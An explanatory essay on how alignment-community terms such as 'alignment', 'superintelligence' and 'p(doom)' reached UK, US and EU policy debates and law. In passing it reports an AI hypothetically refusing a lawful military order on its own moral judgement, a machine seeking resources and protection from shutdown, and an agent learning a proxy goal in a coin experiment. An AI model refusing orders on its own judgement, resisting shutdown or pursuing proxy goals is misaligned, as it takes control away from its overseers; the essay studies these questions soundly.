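# How Metaphors and Terms from the AI Alignment Community Reached Legislatures and Policy Documents

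## Where these words came from and how they reach lawmakers

Since 2023, legislators in several countries have adopted terms for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that began with a small number of philosophers, programmers and bloggers. Members of the UK Parliament now debate "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most of these terms come from the alignment community, a loose network of researchers, writers and campaigners who study how to keep advanced AI doing what people intend. Many members of this community first met on internet forums.

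Three other terms appear often in the same documents. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, including those still under development. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

### The alignment community

Some of the community's central ideas are older than the community. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it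 under control. Legislators who speak of an intelligence explosion today are using Good's term, though they probably got it from much later writers.

The community took shape online in the 1990s and early 2000s, when people interested in radical technology argued about machine intelligence on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who started SL4, co-founded a research group in 2000 that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The group at first hoped to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that such a system would be dangerous by default. He began writing for the blog Overcoming Bias alongside the economist Robin Hanson in 2006, and launched the forum LessWrong in 2009. Contributors to LessWrong coined terms freely, argued from thought experiments and assigned probabilities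 to their beliefs.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the ideas a more academic form and a much larger readership, especially through his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By then the same concerns had reached industry. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. OpenAI's founders made safety part of its stated purpose in 2015, and a group of its former staff started Anthropic in 2021. So the people most alarmed about advanced AI and many of the people building it use the same vocabulary and often have a shared history. As a result, a lawmaker can hear the same term from a campaigner who wants a ban and a chief executive who wants licensing.

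Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, few lawmakers had much reason to notice these terms. The UK's National AI Strategy of September 2021 gave existential risk three paragraphs on the last page of a 62-page document. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), a hostile comment piece in spiked, treats that proportion as about right. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, two widely signed open letters had appeared, the UK government had set up a taskforce in London, and Bletchley Park had hosted an international summit on AI safety.

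### What a metaphor does

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and listeners apply some of what they know about the familiar thing to the unfamiliar one. An official who hears AI described as a weapon will think about proliferation and terrorism, while one who hears it described as the new electricity will think about infrastructure, productivity and who lacks access. Both comparisons are partly accurate, but each obscures the issues that the other highlights.

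*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 such comparisons from expert, official and public debate. Some describe what AI is (a black box, a brain, an alien), while others describe how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. For each one, Maas noted what it brings to policymakers' attention. The shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction that became an internet meme about language models, suggests inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. "Frontier model" suggests danger, opportunity, and a wild space with little organised oversight. Few people who say "frontier AI" now notice that it is a metaphor. Maas calls a comparison this embedded in policy a "foundational metaphor".

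Maas argues that comparisons of this kind matter at five points in the life of a technology. They affect which inventions attract engineers and money, which academic fields study the consequences, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies look natural, and how courts and legislatures fit the technology into existing law. In the clearest precedent, the US military treated "cyberspace" for more than a decade as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space, which widened the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Similarly, calling AI a "product" makes product-safety law look like the obvious tool, but that law does little about problems that arise before a system reaches the market, and much of the alignment community's worry is about those problems.

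Some researchers would rather avoid metaphors for AI. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) argues that modern deep learning is fundamentally new, and that articles likening it to an earlier technology can mislead general readers. Maas accepts much of this, agreeing that an analogy can miss a key trait or credit the technology with one it lacks. But Maas doubts that anyone can avoid analogies altogether, and holds that a metaphor is never simply wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. That seems too lenient. If a comparison attributes to AI systems a feature they do not have, and a policy rests on that feature, the comparison is wrong. Experiments can test how far wording moves opinion. In the one experiment Maas describes, on metaphors for crime, wording changed the size of a majority but did not reverse it.

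### Channels into government

Expert witnesses are the most visible channel. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, emphasizing biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney responded that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reports the exchange and is one of the fullest accounts of the community's reach into a government.

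Open letters work differently, because lawmakers can read their wording aloud as it stands. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described it as part of the background when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit the following month. In January 2026 Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park read the Center's whole sentence to a House of Lords committee, along with a line from the much longer letter of March 2023 that had asked for a pause.

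Advisers and funded fellows are harder to trace because most of their work leaves no public text. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the new Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows worked for the three senators who led on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to direct charity and that ranks AI among the gravest risks. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

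Critics drew two conclusions from this. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would crowd out bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the companies already in front. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Those described in the article disputed both points:

- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Bordelon that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices.
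- Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller firms.
- Blumenthal's office said that the senator made independent decisions.

Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. This evidence shows where the fellows worked but does not connect any of them to a particular phrase in a bill. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, came closest to claiming influence on decisions. He told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND analyses had informed new export controls and a coming executive action, according to the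 Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny had an interest in telling colleagues this, and the analyses may or may not have used the vocabulary.

In London the advisers held public posts. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, led the design of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and then, by Clifford's own account, the preparations and negotiations for the Bletchley summit. Ian Hogarth, another investor, chaired the taskforce a few months after publishing a newspaper essay on "God-like AI". Politico's Laurie Clarke wrote about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping Sunak's plans. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later cited Clarke's article for the view that existential risk had pushed material harms off the agenda. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) questioned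 the taskforce's make-up and whether public money was being used for private benefit. The government replied that Hogarth was responsible for identifying and addressing any personal or business interests that bore on the role. Policy changed a lot between the 2021 strategy and the 2023 summit, but ChatGPT came out in between, and a government with different advisers might have changed course too.

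AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to priorities rather than to money or appointments. It takes long-term risk seriously but argues that AGI and superintelligence get too much attention when highly capable existing models already need governing. Open Philanthropy has defended itself in similar terms throughout. In late 2025, when critics again accused it of spreading doom, its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's "unprecedented risks".

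Newspapers are an underrated channel. In January 2026, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick raised the idea in the Lords that self-improving AI might be the moment humans lose control, which she took from a Guardian interview with Anthropic's chief scientist. Elections are a newer route. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that political action committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money in the US midterms. Campaign money may well decide who sits in a legislature, but any effect it has on lawmakers' wording can't be traced.

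### ControlAI and the House of Lords

Campaign briefings can be traced through public records in at least one case, that of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable and thanked ControlAI for support "in preparing this speech", according to Hansard (2026), the official transcript. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked the group for "the support it is giving me" (Hansard, 2026).

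The group has published its method in unusual detail. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes cold emails, persistent follow-ups and then a meeting of about 45 minutes. Some 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and few had staff with time to study it. The briefing opens with the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, because an unknown policy adviser lacks the standing to claim on her own authority that AI could cause extinction. It then covers statements by ministers and official reports, followed by polling, comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, and research on AI systems that deceive. She also brings press cuttings, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

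Much of the advice concerns language. Citing a LessWrong essay by Yudkowsky on how explanations fail, García Martínez warns against "AGI", "frontier systems" and other jargon, and against mentioning scheming AI systems before laying the groundwork. She recommends lines that a parliamentarian can repeat to a constituent, such as "AI is grown, not built". Even a precise term may be hard to repeat in this way, and that probably explains a good deal about which of the community's phrases reach lawmakers.

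Staffers and MPs who saw ControlAI's draft campaign statement told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside comparison, put the total at 125 by 5 May, with 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The group has also taken the method to Canada, where its organiser, Ishual (2026), reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* briefing more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025.

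ControlAI (2026) takes credit for both Lords debates, and for hearings in the Canadian Parliament whose witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. It also reports that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. That figure covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, who were presumably easier to persuade than the rest. ControlAI helped to write what Lord Fairfax said, but the record does not support the claim that he would have said nothing without its help. He told the committee that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and the question he put down for debate quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service. García Martínez herself lists sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development among the reasons why parliamentarians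 became interested.

By September 2026 the group was supplying legal text as well as talking points. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that it drafted the bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that month, and that private members' bills very rarely become law.

### Grades of entry and of evidence

A word can enter the official record through a speech, a report or a law. Speech in a chamber or hearing carries the least weight, because a member can use a word easily and without committing anyone else. A report by a committee, department or agency carries more, because several people have had to agree on the text. A law carries the most, but the alignment community may lose control over what the word means. Maas points out that courts in many jurisdictions read statutory terms in their ordinary sense, so a judge may not understand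 "frontier AI" as a specialist would. A bill such as Sobel's has the form of a law but no more force than a speech until Parliament passes it.

Evidence that a word came from the alignment community also varies in strength, and the debate of 8 January 2026 includes examples of every level.

| Grade | What it requires | Example from the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Named source | The speaker identifies whose words they are | Lord Goldsmith reads out the extinction statement and names signatories |
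| Acknowledged briefing | The speaker says who helped | Lord Fairfax thanks ControlAI |
| Distinctive phrase | The wording matches the community's and is uncommon elsewhere | Baroness Foster says that AI systems are "grown" |
| Mere resemblance | The thought is similar but could have come from anywhere | Baroness Cass fears that the genie will be "out of the bottle" |

The evidence for a quotation's origin can be stronger than the evidence for how it reached a lawmaker. Lord Goldsmith told the committee that the head of Anthropic had admitted to understanding perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. The origin is certain because he named the speaker. García Martínez had published the same remark eight months earlier in a sample pitch, directly after the line about AI being grown, so a ControlAI briefing is the most likely route. But Lord Goldsmith did not mention a briefing, and the remark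 comes from a publicly available podcast.

Using a term, understanding it, and changing a decision because of it are separate things. Lord Fairfax warned that self-improving machines might lead to a "superintelligence explosion", which combines the community's terms "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion". But he described the same process that Good set out in 1965, so the slip is only weak evidence that he misunderstood it. Correct wording is also weak evidence of understanding, since anyone can read out a sentence from a briefing.

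Effects on decisions are the hardest to show. In January Lord Fairfax asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers, including Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Foster, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of Sobel's bill to prevent such development. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

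## How alignment became a word in law and politics

A witness explained the term "alignment" to US senators in 2023, a British minister has described a research fund named after it, and the European Union's AI Act uses it twice. In ordinary English, people align one thing with another, but those who use the word about AI often don't say what the AI should be aligned with, or change it from one sentence to the next.

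### From friendly AI to company research teams

Yudkowsky first called the goal "friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document for the group that became MIRI, he asked how to build a machine that would remain benevolent towards people even while it rewrote its own code. Outsiders could easily take the phrase to mean an AI with pleasant manners. In 2004 he proposed a more exact target, "coherent extrapolated volition", which meant roughly that the machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This specified that everyone's wishes would count, but nobody knew how to compute them.

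Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the subject a name that academic engineers could accept. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he argued that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of intelligence alone. MIRI titled its technical agenda from about the same time *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Over the next few years, much of the community stopped saying "friendly AI", and many people shortened "value alignment" to "alignment". In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined alignment more narrowly, calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that is aligned in this sense can still be incompetent or serve a bad person.

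Companies then made alignment something they could train into a model, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers get high scores from the second. In January 2022, OpenAI announced a model trained this way, a forerunner of ChatGPT, under the title "Aligning language models to follow instructions". About 40 contractors had supplied the rankings and sample answers. According to the accompanying paper, the model was aligned to the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

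In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could steer AI much smarter than themselves. By the time the Senate called its witnesses that month, "alignment" referred to both an unsolved problem about superintelligence and a routine step in making a chatbot.

### The Senate hearing of 25 July 2023

Three witnesses appeared before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law: Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), only Bengio uses "alignment" as a technical term. He told the senators that governments could act on four things: who has access to powerful systems, whether those systems are aligned, how much raw intellectual power they have, and how much they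 can do in the world. He defined an aligned system as one that behaves "as intended, in agreement with our values and norms". This definition combines two requirements, and a system can meet the first without meeting the second. For example, a system that helps a fraudster write convincing emails may be acting exactly as the fraudster intends.

The fullest explanation that day was in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. Party A cannot list every circumstance, so Party B can keep to the letter of the contract and still defeat its purpose. Bengio noted that this problem was the subject of the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics, and that any lawmaker has watched companies do the same thing to a statute. The comparison suits its audience well because it draws on their own work and doesn't depend on any belief about machine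 consciousness. It also shows why patching loopholes may fail. People tend to close a loophole only after someone has exploited it, and with a very capable system the first exploitation could be disastrous.

But a contract has named parties, a written text and a court to interpret it, whereas developers do not write down a language model's goals in this way. Russell said at the same hearing that such systems learn by imitating human writing, so "we don't even know what their objectives are". A senator who knew only the contract comparison might conclude that better drafting would solve the problem.

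Bengio also applied the term to harms that already existed. He wrote that a chatbot that insults its user is misaligned, and so is a vision system that recognises Black people's faces less reliably than other people's. Putting bias and extinction under one heading partly answered critics who feared that discussion of extinction would draw attention away from bias. But used this broadly, "misalignment" covers almost anything an AI system does that somebody dislikes.

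Russell, who had done much to spread the idea of value alignment, talked to the senators about "the problem of control" instead. He asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and recalled King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. His modern example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks and ended up with software that manipulated users. Amodei described "constitutional AI", in which Anthropic writes a set of principles and trains the model to comply with them, and he said repeatedly that the results were imperfect.

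None of the senators adopted the term. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, imagined a chatbot "aligned and integrated and folded into Search", and Amodei told the chair, Richard Blumenthal, that he was "very aligned" with one of Blumenthal's suggestions, but both were using the word in its ordinary sense. Blumenthal did repeat, within minutes, Russell's joke that aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and humanity had sent an out-of-office reply. By December, however, the word was in the title of a Senate forum. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) gives the forum's subject as "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

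### European law and a British research fund

The term "alignment" reached European law through the Bletchley summit. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned in a declaration there of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same ten words appear in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which became law the following summer, in a list of the systemic risks that general-purpose AI models could pose. The recital attributes the concern to "international approaches", and the match is too long to be a coincidence. Few phrases from the alignment community can be traced so clearly from a diplomatic text to a statute. The two texts do not show who drafted the phrase for the summit or how much the European legislators discussed it.

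A recital explains the reasons for a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty of its own. The Act's articles create the duties, and they require companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Annex XI lists the technical documents these companies must keep, including a description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The annex treats alignment as something a company does to a model before selling it, while the recital uses the word for the match between a machine and what people intend. A company could therefore document its alignment training in full and still sell a model that does not do what people intend.

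In Britain, the word appears in the name of a funded research programme. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. According to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied to the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, described it as a consortium distributing £15 million to speed up research. She mentioned it while explaining how the institute tracks AI's ability to evade human control, just after saying that the institute was looking for ways to build systems that are "beneficial, reliable and aligned with human values". Control and good values might conflict, because a machine with firm values of its own might be harder to control, but ministers can easily treat them as a single aim.

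### Four meanings and one refused order

Someone who calls an AI system aligned may mean that it follows its operator's instructions, behaves as its developer intended, acts in accordance with human values, or scores well on some measure used in training. Philosophers have drawn finer distinctions. In a 2020 paper, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind separated six possible targets of alignment, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. The four meanings above are enough to show where politicians misunderstand one another because they use the word differently.

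On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI and American power. According to the press report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), Representative John McGuire of Virginia was concerned that an AI system might keep US forces from taking lethal action because the model had reached a "moral" conclusion of its own. The report paraphrases McGuire and does not mention alignment, but his concern is directly relevant to it.

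| What "aligned" means | Is a system that refuses a lethal order on moral grounds aligned? |
|---|---|
| It follows the operator's instructions | No. The officer gave an order and the system did not carry it out. |
| It matches the developer's intent | Yes, if the developer meant it to refuse such orders. No, if the developer meant it to obey. |
| It matches human values | Yes, if the order was wrong. No, if the strike was justified. People will disagree about which it was. |
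| It passes a training measure | Yes, if the measure rewarded refusing violent requests, whatever the facts of the case. |

If an AI system refused an order to bomb a building full of civilians, it would be doing what the American armed forces require of their own members, who have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. But a system might also refuse a lawful and urgent order because the people who rated its answers in training marked down anything violent. An observer would see the same refusal in both cases, and perhaps the same moral explanation on the screen. McGuire was speaking from an operator's point of view. More research on aligning AI with human values might well make his problem worse, and a legislature that votes money for "alignment" may include members who want opposite things from it.

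The same case had come up at the December 2023 forum. Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank sceptical of doomsday claims, began by thanking the senators for the chance to discuss how to ensure that AI "aligns with its designers' goals". A few lines later, Omaar changed the standard to human values and warned that systems which do not align with them "may launch (or refuse to launch)" weapons. By including refusal, Omaar acknowledged that inaction can be a failure too, but treated both as the same kind of error without saying how anyone would tell which was the error. Omaar also moved from designers' goals to human values as though the two could not conflict, although the goals of a weapon's designer would probably conflict with the values of the people within its range.

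### Changed goals and goals never learned

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords in the January 2026 debate that by "misaligned" he meant systems "whose goals have been changed" and therefore no longer match what is good for humanity. This definition suggests a machine that started with the right goals and then lost them through sabotage, tampering or its own drift.

The usual technical worry is that the system never acquired the right goals. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour as long as conditions don't change. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2022 study. They trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.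 During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's perfect score which goal it had learned.

The difference matters for policy. If misalignment means that someone or something has altered a sound system, the natural remedies are computer security measures, such as access controls, checks for tampering and penalties for intruders, and the developer looks like a victim. If the system never had the intended goal, the fault lies in how the developer trained and tested it, and guarding the finished model will not fix the problem.

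Lord Strasburger's definition does fit some real cases. Anyone with a copy of an openly released model can retrain it for another purpose, and Bengio told the Senate that a user can replace a harmless goal with a malicious one by changing the instructions, though he counted that as misuse. Lord Strasburger seems to have understood the danger better than his definition suggests, because elsewhere in his speech he described a machine that seeks resources and protection from shutdown to help it achieve its long-term goals, which it could do without those goals having changed.

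Lord Markham, a Conservative, spoke in the same debate of "the dangers of non-alignment" and of AI pursuing objectives different from "our own". He wanted heavy investment in opening up models and checking that they "really are aligned". But he worried most that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first. Checking that models are aligned with their operators would not help with that danger, because a superintelligence that faithfully served al-Qaeda would pass.

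### The charge of strategic polysemy

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that the AI industry benefits from polysemy, the property of having several related meanings. A term such as "alignment", "agent" or "reasoning" has a rich everyday sense and a much thinner technical one. The public, investors and officials hear the everyday sense, but when someone objects that the claim is exaggerated, the speaker can retreat to the technical definition. The paper calls this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". It does not claim that speakers always mean to deceive. On its account, it is enough that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions reward the people who benefit from it.

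For policymakers, they write, "alignment" evokes moral harmony between machines and human values. Engineers usually put it into practice through narrow proxies, such as a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers can therefore "gesture toward ethical assurance" while committing themselves only to particular techniques or benchmark scores. The authors add a historical point. When an older, rule-based AI program did something its developer had not intended, people called it a bug, and the developer was expected to remove it. To call the same thing misalignment makes it sound like a philosophical mismatch between humans and machines, which companies then manage after release. In a list of plain-language substitutes for researchers who talk to journalists and officials, LaCroix and colleagues suggest describing alignment as how closely a model's output matches developer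 or user preferences, or more simply as "a software bug or design defect". (The simpler version must be meant for misalignment.)

The paper is right about the gap between the two senses of "alignment", as OpenAI's 40 contractors and the different uses of the word in recital 110 and Annex XI illustrate. Its evidence of harm is weaker, because it analyses language and does not test what any policymaker understood by the word. At the July 2023 hearing, Bengio called the alignment problem "unsolved" and said that no current advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control. A senator who learned the word from him would have been less reassured about AI, so the paper's charge fits company announcements better than this testimony.

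"Bug" is also an imperfect term, because it suggests a faulty line of code that a programmer can find and correct, and a trained neural network has no such line. "Design defect" is already a term in American product liability law, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a badly designed product causes. If legislators adopted the term, they might spend less time on research grants and more on who should be able to sue.

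One defence of the word is that its looseness lets people work together who would never agree on a definition. LaCroix and colleagues concede that ambiguity can be useful between people with a shared background and is sometimes harmless. The general argument is much older. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied a natural history museum in California where professional zoologists, amateur collectors and trappers had cooperated for years despite having quite different purposes. They credited this partly to what they called boundary objects, such as specimens and maps, which each group could use in its own way while still recognising them as the same thing.

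"Alignment" is vague enough for people who disagree about AI risk to use the same word. MIRI expects people to lose control of very capable AI and ITIF doubts most such scenarios, but both could speak at a forum with "alignment" in its title. At the April 2026 roundtable, ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, told lawmakers that he did not think AI was "going to kill us", and then urged the federal government to fund AI safety research seriously. This vagueness does little harm in research funding, because a grant can support several interpretations at once, but it matters more in a weapons contract or a legal duty, where somebody has to comply with a particular interpretation.

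### Research money, tests, duties and who decides

The phrase "the alignment problem" makes alignment sound like a scientific question with an answer that can be found, and the obvious response to such a question is to pay researchers to work on it. Bengio asked the senators to spend at least as much on safety as the world was spending on making AI more capable. Actual spending is far below that. Baroness Lloyd mentioned £15 million for the Alignment Project and, in the same speech, more than £500 million for a unit that helps British AI companies grow.

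The word also encourages evaluations, because when someone claims that a system is aligned, others will want to check. Amodei put testing and auditing at the centre of his advice and warned that without good measurement any regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He also expected testers to pass an unsafe system at some point, and the coin experiment shows how that can happen. He therefore supported a power to recall models as well.

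Legal duties on developers must be more precise than the word "alignment". Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, argues that AI companies should have to show that a product meets safety criteria before they sell it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and sandwiches must. He admits that nobody knows how to write a criterion that excludes exactly those systems that threaten human existence. He also has little faith in existing training methods, and compares RLHF and constitutional AI to nuclear plants that leak continuously and often explode. He therefore proposes taking systems off the market for conduct that an inspector could recognise, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. Officials could enforce such a rule without deciding whether a system was aligned.

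The word "alignment" did not prompt all these proposals. Blumenthal listed licences, testing and independent audits in his opening statement, before the witnesses had spoken, and said they came from earlier hearings. The Alignment Project is stronger evidence of the word's influence, because the term defines what the project's money is for.

The word "alignment" makes it easy to skip the question of who decides what an AI system should be aligned to. Hawley raised that question in his own terms when Amodei explained that Anthropic instructs its model not to produce misinformation. He asked whether the company also told it not to help massive companies make a profit. He said that what counts as ethical is "in the eye of the beholder" and will depend on who controls the technology. Google, for example, might sincerely consider it ordinary business to hold people's attention for as long as possible.

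Hawley also raised a Wall Street Journal article about workers in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT, for average pay of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. He treated this as exploitation, which it was, but such workers also make some of the judgements that training depends on. Amodei replied that constitutional AI needs less of this labour, because one copy of the model helps to train another. That may spare people some terrible work, but it also means that fewer people outside the company influence the training, and the company still writes the principles.

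Gabriel's 2020 paper argues that, because people disagree deeply about morality, the task is to find principles they could accept as fair, rather than to discover the one true morality and build it into AI. Legislatures exist to do something close to this, but very little of the July 2023 hearing concerned how a public body might choose such principles. Bengio came closest when he discussed research on defences against rogue AI. He wanted several democracies to run this research together, so that if one of them stopped being a democracy, it would not be the only country with power over a superhuman machine.

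## How p(doom) reached the US Senate

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the December 2023 Senate forum that had "alignment" in its title by asking each guest for their "p(doom)". The term means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

The term p(doom) follows the mathematical notation P(x), the probability of x. It began as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke, among AI researchers and the "rationalists", as many people around LessWrong call themselves. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a LessWrong comment of May 2009. Few outsiders heard it before 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. Interviewers then started asking people for their p(doom). Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade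 Commission, put hers at about 15 per cent. The New York Times ran a column on the term on 6 December 2023, the day of the forum.

### The forum of 6 December 2023

Schumer had set up nine private "AI Insight Forums" because he thought ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with the technology. The eighth dealt with long-term risks. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists its 17 guests. They included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng of AI Fund represented investors who think the danger is exaggerated. A trade unionist, a biosecurity specialist, a robot maker and an expert on Chinese science also attended.

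In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and asked the guests for new metaphors, because he found the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons clumsy. The published text does not contain the term p(doom), but according to Miller, Schumer gave each guest at the meeting thirty seconds or less to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence.

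Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* bases its account of the question on people who were in the room. One of them, who asked not to be named, called it "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but would not give his own number.

Bourgon told Miller that his figure was somewhere in the double digits. He did not think it useful to be more exact, because the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) and Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) would all be unacceptable. Hodan Omaar of ITIF gave no figure, but put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question, saying that the threat was a decision problem and not a probability,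 because "we're not just trying to predict the weather here".

Omaar had made the same comparison in writing, recalling fears that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would destroy the Earth. Those fears proved wrong, and Omaar was right that experts had helped to spread them. But physicists also had good evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them, while there is no comparable record for machines more capable than people.

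Russell also told Miller that several guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. At least six of the 17 guests worked for or invested in companies that built or sold AI. The forum was closed, so outsiders cannot check Russell's account. People with a financial interest do not always give low estimates, since the chief executive of Anthropic has given an estimate of 25 per cent.

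A week later, Ng (2023) wrote in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* that the chance of a misaligned AI accidentally wiping people out was "vanishingly small". He had given GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans cause most of them. He varied the instructions, but the model never used the function and instead chose milder options, such as a publicity campaign. This is evidence about GPT-4, but Schumer had asked about artificial general intelligence, which GPT-4 was not.

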